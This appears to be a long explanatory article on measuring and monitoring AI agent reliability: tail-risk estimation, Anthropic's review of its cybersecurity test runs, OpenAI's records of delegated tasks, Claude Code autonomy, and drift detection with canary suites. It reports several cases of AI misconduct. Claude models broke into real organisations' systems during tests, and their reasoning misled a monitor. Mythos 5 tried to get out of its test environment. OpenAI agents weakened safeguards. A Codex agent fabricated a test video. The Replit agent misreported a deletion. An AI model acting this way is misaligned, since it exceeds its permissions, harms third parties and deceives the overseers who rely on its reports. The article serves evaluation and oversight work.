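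When the sample does contain every important kind of input, the forecast tends to be slightly too high because of how the method estimates how rare each score is. One safety margin can't correct for both errors, so an operator needs to know which one applies.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small sample and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the gap between the forecast and the real result. On new grids, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of 14. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, the error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest chance of a leak also fell. On the toxic prompts, with a gentler form of training, the error fell by a factor of 3.2.

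Training can also make a model more predictable by making it worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out the rule that stops training from raising any risk score, the squared error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to more than 50%. For operators, the more important limit is that the training tasks must include the rare dangerous kind. The method can help with traps that someone has already thought of, but there is no evidence yet that it helps with others.

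### The cost of estimating small probabilities

For an agent, each query is a whole task, so measuring a small probability of disaster means running the same task thousands of times.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of runs with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often, sample from that version, and correct for the change:

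p ≈ (1/k) Σ [P(x_i)/U(x_i)] h(x_i)

Here k is the number of samples, and P(x_i) and U(x_i) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to answer x_i. h(x_i) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful answer that is 50 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one fiftieth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to estimate such probabilities and suggests using the results as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

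Angell and colleagues also showed how much a single attempt can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. The wording mattered even more. For one request, the worst of 25 innocent rewordings raised the probability of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from less than one in a million to 19%. A test with one fixed wording per request would have missed almost all of that risk.

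Angell and colleagues report that their estimates also predict the worst case on unseen queries, but this was an easy test. They split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly every unseen query was a rewording of a request already in the sample, and the simulated deployment was little more than twice the sample's size. Their experiments cover single answers from models without extended reasoning, and nobody has yet shown that these forecasts work for an agent that uses tools for days.

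### What Anthropic found in its old test runs

Companies can also search past runs for severe failures. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and entered another company's systems, Anthropic reviewed the records of 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

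In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found runs that the first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic reports that this found the same four incidents, now comprising seven runs, and no others of similar severity.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither is a useful failure rate, because the larger set includes many runs in which the model had no open connection and no instruction to attack anything. A useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which the model could have reached a real target. The seven runs are also not independent, since in four of them the model attacked the same organisation in the same test.

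Anthropic also changed its judgement of the incidents. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. In September, after a closer study, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's account of its panic.

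Anthropic rated the four incidents separately, which revealed differences that a count would hide. It considered the Claude Mythos 5 incident the most serious. When researchers reran parts of the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, that model kept going and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. An internal research model stopped by itself once it realised its mistake, which Anthropic had cited in July as a hopeful sign. However, when researchers reran that model from earlier points, it usually continued the attack, so the original outcome had been lucky.

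The incidents were rare mainly because the situation was rare. When Anthropic simulated it, with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic's tests before release had never included such a situation, so they did not reveal this behavior. This is the same problem as the missing traps in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiment, and running the existing tests more often would not have solved it.

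Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and further safeguards are active. But in simulated coding jobs unrelated to cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundaries of its test environment about 60% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

Reviewing old runs works only if the reviewer can recognise a failure. Anthropic tried one of its automatic monitors on the Mythos 5 record, and it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. With the model's written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%, so the model's claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well. The scan of 481 million records found all four known incidents, but this is weak evidence that the search was thorough, because a scan that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. METR has agreed to investigate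 independently, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents.

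## How AI companies record what their agents finish unaided

Anthropic searched its old test runs for rare disasters, but AI companies also have records of the everyday jobs that employees give to agents. Unlike benchmark tasks, these are jobs that somebody needed done. The records are limited because employees choose which jobs to hand over and few jobs come with an answer key. An agent also usually does each job only once, so a success rate from these records can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that might fail any of them.

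### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company measured what coding agents finish unaided for its own researchers, a group that includes managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI agent acting as a classifier judges whether the coding agent did what the researcher asked. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time they would take a person. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that a model estimated these times in a related study of OpenAI's customers.

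On 18 November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its method and gave the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
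| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered more than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model. They did so in 25% of jobs that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs the finished model for its users.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the 25% unaided completion rate as a 75% failure rate. That is too harsh, because the other 75% can include jobs that an agent completed after a person stepped in. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of tasks in that band unaided, their total success rate in the band, with or without help, was more than 70%.

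The 79% figure may overstate how well the agent does. Most checks of a healthy training run should find nothing wrong. If one check in twenty involved a real problem, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 95% of the time and miss every problem. Someone who relies on the agent to watch an expensive run needs to know what share of the real problems it caught.

### When an AI model marks the work

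The September success rates leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If those were 20% of all tasks and the reported success rate were 46%, the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI's chart also leaves out points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, but 50 sessions is still a small sample. At a success rate of 46%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 percentage points either way.

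The classifier will also make mistakes. If r is the reported success rate, s the share of real successes that the classifier accepts and f the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the true rate is

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

If s is 0.95 and f is 0.10, the true rates for two-to-four-hour tasks were 15% in March and 42% in October, instead of 23% and 46%. Wrongly accepted failures inflate low rates the most, so a classifier with constant error rates would make the improvement look smaller than it was. But f may rise if newer agents are better at making failed work look finished, and some of the apparent progress would then be false.

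Some evidence of progress doesn't depend on the classifier. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main internal technical support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. If the agents' answers had mostly been useless, people would probably have kept asking their colleagues.

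### People delegate what they expect to work

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The rise in the share of tasks agents finish unaided could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

For example, suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. Researchers who delegate equal numbers of each will see a success rate of 50%. Once they learn to keep the hard tasks for themselves, the rate rises to 70%, although the agent hasn't changed. They then get a new model that succeeds at 95%, 70% and 40%, and go back to delegating all three kinds equally. The rate falls to about 68%, even though the new model is better at every kind of task.

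The mix of work that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents changed between January and August. They used agents more for every kind of work, with notable growth in monitoring runs and in technical help. If they had delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring runs and serving code, with constant success rates of 79% and 25%, then increasing the share of monitoring from zero to 39% would have raised the overall success rate from 25% to 46%. That is almost the whole rise that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

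The real shift was surely less extreme, and the agents probably improved too. METR chooses its own tasks, so its results don't depend on which tasks employees choose to delegate. At METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months, time horizons would have grown almost fourfold between March and October.

Delegating more ambitious tasks lowers the success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, who had submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Axios reports that this share reached 25.6% by June in a 0.1% sample of users who allowed OpenAI to train on their requests. If many of these long tasks failed, the average success rate could have dropped while each user got more done.

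OpenAI could remove part of the problem by calculating a success rate for each kind and length of task, then weighting those rates by March's mix of tasks. Waymo does something similar when it weights human crash rates by where its cars drive. But this wouldn't account for choices within a category, such as a researcher keeping the most delicate serving code for themselves. To correct for those choices, OpenAI would have to give agents a random sample of tasks or rerun March's tasks with October's agents.

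Anthropic publishes a figure with a different denominator, which is all of its AI research and development work, weighted by the time the work would take people. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. With this denominator, Anthropic can't raise the figure by delegating only easy tasks. But the figure isn't a success rate, because Claude could lead 26% of the work and fail at another 26% that people then had to do themselves.

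### Are in-house horizons really tens of times shorter?

Naam argues that records like these disprove the best-known forecasts of AI progress. The comparison mentioned earlier put METR-style 80% horizons at 33 times those inside OpenAI. Naam gets a ratio of 41 with figures from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both ratios are meant to compare matching models. With Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for the strongest models on 1 September, the ratios rise to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which implies in-house 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

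The published success rates support these horizons, though they are surprisingly short for agents that finish almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. METR's logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, so two success rates are enough to fit it. The table places the tasks in each band at the band's geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours.

| | Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.00 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
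| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

October's 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's figure of 12 minutes. The table is also consistent with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than METR's trend. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold.

However, the 80% horizons are fragile because they depend on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks had been worse, at 30% instead of 35%, the slope would have been steeper and the 80% horizon, which is supposed to measure dependable work, would have more than doubled to 36 minutes.

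The 50% horizon is a fairer comparison because it lies within the range of the data. If the work week that METR reported for recent models means 40 hours at 50% success, it is 18 times OpenAI's in-house horizon, so the gap is large even without extrapolating to 80%.

Much of this gap could come from how success is defined. METR gives its agents clear instructions and nobody steps in, while an OpenAI researcher may step in on a task that the agent would have completed anyway. If agents succeeded at 70% of four-to-eight-hour tasks when aided successes are counted too, the 50% horizon would be about 20 hours, assuming the same slope. This overstates what agents can do alone, since some of those tasks would have failed without help. The figure comparable to METR's is therefore between 2 and 20 hours. To narrow that range, OpenAI would have to find out which interventions were necessary.

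Some delegated tasks may also be impossible, for instance because the researcher's idea doesn't work or the agent lacks access to something. METR tries to remove such tasks, but a company's records include them. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks at every length were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be 78 minutes. That fivefold difference is substantial but much smaller than a 33-fold one.

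Task lengths may not be comparable either. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who works on the code every day might need twenty minutes for a job that takes a newcomer two hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume an experienced researcher, the same task could fall into a much shorter band there.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job people can give an agent unsupervised. But the ratio of 33 combines differences in the tasks, the scoring and how success is defined, so it doesn't measure how wrong METR's chart is.

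### Unaided does not mean correct

An agent can finish a job without help and still get it wrong. The following invented record of 100 tasks separates the two.

| | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervened | 46 | 14 |
| Somebody intervened | 24 | 16 |

The agent produced a correct result on 70% of the tasks overall, and its unaided success rate is 46%. Of the 60 untouched results, 14 (23%) were wrong. Someone who plans to use the results without checking them needs this error rate, which can't be read from either the success rate or the intervention rate alone.

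These wrong results can be hard to spot. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking an older version of Codex to find the change that introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, and the agent produced one that convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to produce the effect. The next change it named was the right one. If Luu had accepted the video, the session would have had one fewer intervention, and a classifier that relied on the video would have recorded a success.

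The rate of unaided completion can also rise because people pay less attention to their agents and so intervene less. Someone running four agents will miss mistakes that they would have caught with one. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the average was 5.7 per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average.

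A completion rate also leaves out damage to anything other than the task. EconoTimes reports that in October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If the agents also did what they were asked, a completion rate would count both tasks as successes. Even if both were counted as failures, they would hardly change a rate based on thousands of sessions.

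Agents that often need help can still be valuable, provided that someone checks their work. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", yet when a survey asked them a hypothetical question, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as one that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still need help with most of its long jobs.

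### How long people leave Claude Code alone

Anthropic has measured how people supervise agents, which is easier to observe than whether the agents' work was right. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026 and uses two sources. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, but it sees only individual tool calls in its public API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude.

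Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the decline came partly from this larger, more varied group of users and partly from people returning to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

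Turn length is weak evidence of reliability, because a faster model does the same job in a shorter turn and an agent stuck in a loop produces a long one. Turn length also rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits and the product's design mattered as well as the model's ability.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, and mentions METR's 50% horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because a time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent runs. However, with a slope of 0.6, like that of Opus 4.6, an agent with a five-hour horizon at 50% has an 80% horizon of only half an hour, so users who check on Claude well before the five-hour mark may be judging its reliability correctly.

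Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. New users approve every action beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. An operator might therefore see interruptions almost double as its users gain experience and wrongly conclude that the agent had become worse.

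Users also interrupt for different reasons. Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to missing technical context or corrections, and 17% to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. In another 19%, users had already received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. The interruptions in this 19% don't indicate failure, so counting every interruption as a failure makes an agent look less reliable than it is.

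Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Good questions make an agent safer, but if a company counts every human reply as an intervention, an agent that asks before deleting a file will have a lower unaided success rate than one that guesses correctly.

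Among Anthropic's own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The improvement in both measures is encouraging, but Claude itself judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded. Anthropic also doesn't give the actual success rates. Doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and the difference matters to someone deciding whether to check the results.

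### One action in 125 cannot be undone

Anthropic had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic also estimates that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% involved a person in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

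The 0.8% roughly measures exposure, or how often agents have a chance to make a mistake that nobody can undo. It is not a failure rate, since most emails to customers are presumably correct. It also understates how common such chances are per job. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that makes 100 tool calls in a job would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. In practice, they are probably common among agents that send messages or move money and rare among agents that only edit code. Software engineering accounts for almost half of all calls in the sample, and its long series of file edits lowers the average.

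People were also less involved in harder tasks, with some form of human involvement in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, so people tend to check less of the work when an agent has the most opportunities to go wrong.

Claude can also misjudge a single call, because it may not be able to tell whether a trade was real or part of a test, or whether a deleted file had a backup. The Replit agent wrongly reported that its deletion was permanent, even though it had access to the project. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions, so it can't tell how many jobs included an irreversible action or how many of those actions were mistakes. The businesses that run the agents could find out from their own logs, by counting the emails, payments and deletions and checking a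 random sample of each.

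## Detecting a decline in a running agent

Operators can also use logs to detect when an agent gets worse. An agent may change even if its operator changes nothing, because the provider can update the model, alter the software around it or move it to different servers. Engineers call such a change drift when it is gradual or unannounced. In some of the best-documented cases, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse results for weeks in 2025 and again in 2026. Both times, users complained before Anthropic's own tests had found the cause.

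### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the first decline to the infrastructure that runs the models. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

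The other two faults began around 25 August. A wrong setting occasionally made models produce words that rarely fit the context, such as Thai in the middle of an English answer. New code for choosing the next word also triggered a hidden bug that could discard the most probable word. A workaround had masked this bug since December 2024, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

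Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, ends on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault.

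Before these releases, Anthropic had run benchmarks, done spot checks, and tried changes on small groups of users. Anthropic concludes that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude also often recovers from a single mistake, so a damaged model can still pass a test. Privacy rules slowed the search by keeping engineers from freely reading the conversations that had gone wrong.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is hard to detect from an average success rate. If a model normally succeeds 90% of the time and always fails on affected requests, the fault lowers its success rate to 89.3%. An evaluator would need about 28,000 test runs before the fault and 28,000 during it for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the success rate would fall to 75.6%, and about 100 runs before and 100 during would be enough.

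Looking for the symptom itself requires far fewer answers. If a healthy model never puts Thai into an English answer, one case is enough to raise the alarm. By the rule of three, a symptom that affects 0.8% of answers has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 375 answers. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters, written evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the live system.

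The average per request also doesn't show how unevenly the problem affected users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a whole bad session while most noticed nothing.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Tests of the live model do not cover every product built on it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems that arose in the software around the model and did not affect companies that called Claude directly through the API.

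| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March – 10 April | Cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things |
| 16 – 20 April | Told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

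The first change was more a misjudgement than a failure of detection. Anthropic's tests had shown that the new default slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter, and the company announced the change inside the product. It reversed the decision after users said they would rather wait.

The second change got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and two unrelated changes made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week. A test that starts every task afresh and runs it without a break would never have triggered this bug.

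Anthropic tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and saw no decline. It found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of many evaluations can fall by chance, but this one fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have. It will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. Changes that could make Claude less capable will also get a waiting period and a gradual release. The gradual release may be the most useful of these measures because Anthropic can compare users who have the change with users who don't, on the same day and with similar work.

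LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, a technology executive at the consultancy Digiterre, who noted that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. By then, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) had reported widespread complaints. Some heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026).

### What thousands of session logs recorded

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects her to the account that posted it. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she filed it on 2 April and based it on 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports the same totals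 and gives the details. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that report from logs of benvanik's work.

| Behaviour | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

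A script also checked for phrases that suggested Claude was stopping early, asking for needless permission or blaming a fault on existing code. It fired 173 times between 8 and 25 March and, according to the report, had never fired before then. The report attributes all of this to Claude reasoning less before acting.

Measures like these are attractive because an operator can calculate them long before anyone knows whether the agent's work was correct. One example is how often the agent edits a file it hasn't read. But these measures describe the agent's habits, which also depend on the work it is given, and here the work changed a great deal. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, spread across ten projects.

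The baseline also rests on little data. If 72 edits were 6.2% of the total, Claude made only about 1,160 edits in the good period, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. The weekly figures are 21.8 reads per edit in the first week, which has only three days of data, and 6.3 in the second. The report counts both weeks as good, but the drop between them is proportionally as large as the later drop that the report presents as a collapse.

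Some of the report's other numbers are unreliable. The script's firings total 149 by category but 176 by day. The count of zero before 8 March may only mean that the script didn't exist yet, since the report describes it as a response to the new behaviour. Checking the older messages against the same list of phrases would show whether the script would have fired on them. The report also describes an 80-fold rise in requests to the model from February to March, but it lists only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts in February. Each prompt needs at least one request, so the February count must be incomplete.

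Anthropic's head of Claude Code joined the online discussion, but the company gave its fullest reply in its April account. There it confirmed two changes that could have made Claude less careful, the lower default effort and the lost reasoning, and denied that it ever intentionally degrades its models. The dates of these changes only partly fit the logs. Reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change, and the second came after 23 March. The lower default effort could therefore explain the fall from about 2.8 to 2.0, but not the larger fall before it.

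The report also blames Anthropic's decision in early March to hide Claude's reasoning from users. But it estimates that the median length of that reasoning rose from about 560 characters just before the change to about 600 after it. Laurenzo was right that Claude Code had got worse in some ways, but the logs don't show that Anthropic caused a decline in February.

User complaints are an even noisier signal than logs. In an online discussion reproduced by frontpage, someone who runs an AI product reports that heavy users always think the model is getting worse, even when every statistic shows otherwise. Users have also praised improvements that this operator had announced but not yet released. An operator can use complaints to decide when and where to look for a decline, but they are poor evidence of how large it is.

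### A weekly test at a small company

Small operators can test their own agents, even though they can't inspect a provider's servers. Yash, who runs two agents at a company called Voltade, describes testing them in *How I Evaluate AI Agents (and Why Most Teams Get It Wrong)*. One answers customers on WhatsApp, the other looks for government contracts, and together they handle a few hundred tasks a day.

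A canary suite is a fixed set of tasks that an operator reruns on a schedule to detect drift. Yash runs one with 50 test inputs every Monday, and another AI model scores the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, empathy and completeness. After one model update, the customer agent's average empathy score dropped from 4.2 to 3.4 overnight, although Yash hadn't changed the code or the prompts. The score recovered once he adjusted the prompts.

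The tests also detected a slower decline, from 4.1 to 3.6 over two weeks. The agent's conversation history had grown so long that it was crowding out the instructions. Yash investigates any change of more than 0.3 from one week to the next, but a steady decline of 0.5 over two weeks is only 0.25 a week. The operator should also compare each score with a fixed starting point, or a slow decline can continue without ever triggering an investigation.

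A scheduling error, rather than poor answers, caused a more expensive failure. The second agent ran every hour instead of every day, which wasted $300 because Yash had no record of what a normal day cost. He now gets an alert when a task costs more than three times its recent average. If he applied the same limit to total daily spending, an hourly schedule would exceed it on the first day, since it costs 24 times as much as a daily one.

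Only 23% of the customer agent's failures were crashes, timeouts or other errors that ordinary software monitoring would catch. In 36%, the agent did nothing when it should have acted, for instance because it did not recognise a message as a question. Yash looks for these missed actions by comparing the number of messages received with the number answered, and investigates if the share answered falls below 95%. At 300 messages a day, 15 could go unanswered without triggering an investigation.

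### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

When an AI judge grades a canary suite, a change in either the agent or the judge can change the score. Suppose a judge initially grades everything correctly and an agent succeeds 90% of the time. If the agent then drops to 85% while an update makes the judge accept a third of failures, the reported rate is 85% plus 5%, which is still 90%. An update that makes the judge stricter can also lower the reported rate when the agent hasn't changed.

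Yash checks the judge for drift by having it grade 20 old answers every week and comparing its scores with human ones. He revises the scoring instructions if the correlation falls below 0.85. This catches a judge that starts ranking answers differently, but not one that becomes uniformly harsher. If a judge gives four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2 one week and 4, 3, 2 and 1 the next, its correlation with the human scores doesn't change. A fall in the empathy score from 4.2 to 3.4 could come entirely from such a shift. The recovery after Yash changed the agent's prompts makes that unlikely here, but comparing average scores as well as the correlation would have ruled it out directly.

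The simplest safeguard is to save the agent's old answers and have today's judge grade them again. If this week's answers average 3.4 and last week's still average 4.2, the agent has changed, but if last week's have also dropped to 3.4, the judge has changed. The operator should also keep the judge's model version, instructions and settings the same. If the provider is retiring that version, the operator should have the old and new judges grade the same saved answers before switching, to measure the difference.

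A judge that stays the same between evaluations can still be biased. *How I Evaluate AI Agents (and Why Most Teams Get It Wrong)* reports that judges favor longer answers by about 15%, regardless of quality. An update that makes an agent wordier could therefore raise its score while making it more tiresome for customers. Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, and using a separate judge for each quality being graded.

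People therefore need to check some of the work. Yash reads 5–10% of the agents' outputs, or 20 to 30 a day. His agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.54 to 0.78 as he improved the scoring instructions. Reviewers should grade an answer before they see the judge's score, because the score may sway them.

### Fixed tasks and live work

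Because the tasks in a fixed suite stay the same, they can't be the reason for a change in the score. In live work, an unchanged agent will look worse if customers start asking harder questions, just as OpenAI's success rates depended on which jobs its researchers delegated. But a fixed suite doesn't measure how the agent handles requests that aren't in it, and it becomes less representative as the business changes.

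Using both helps narrow down the cause. When both scores fall, the agent or the judge has probably changed. When only the live score falls, customers may be asking for different things, or the agent may have a fault that the suite doesn't trigger, like the bug in resumed Claude Code sessions. An operator could test for that bug by leaving some test sessions idle for two hours before continuing them.

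Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures and moving tasks into the regular suite once the agent handles them well. But adding tasks means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If an agent passes 45 of 50 tasks and the operator adds five that it always fails, its score falls from 90% to 82% even though the agent has not changed. New tasks should be scored separately until they have past results to compare against.

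A reviewer who reads 25 random live outputs a day has only a 2.5% daily chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 outputs, so it makes sense to read every large refund and every deletion as well. Those cases need a separate failure rate because they were chosen for being risky.

### What fifty tasks a day can detect

Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 90% of 50 daily tasks. If the tasks are equally hard and the runs are independent, the standard error of each day's score is

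√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042

or 4.2 percentage points. Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to decide when such variation is too large to ignore. The chart has a centre line at the normal value and limits three standard errors on either side. Here the lower limit is about 77%, so the alarm sounds when the agent passes 38 tasks or fewer.

While the agent is healthy, this produces a false alarm about once every 310 days. But if the true success rate drops to 85%, so that the agent fails 50% more often, the chance of an alarm on any given day is only 6%, and the operator would wait an average of 16 days for one.

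The number of runs needed to compare two periods is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, known as 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 85%, n is about 680 runs before and 680 after, or two weeks of daily tests on each side. If a long record has already established the 90%, about 320 runs after the change are enough.

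A cumulative chart uses the same daily scores more efficiently. It adds up the shortfalls below a reference value halfway between the two rates:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 87.5 − xₜ)

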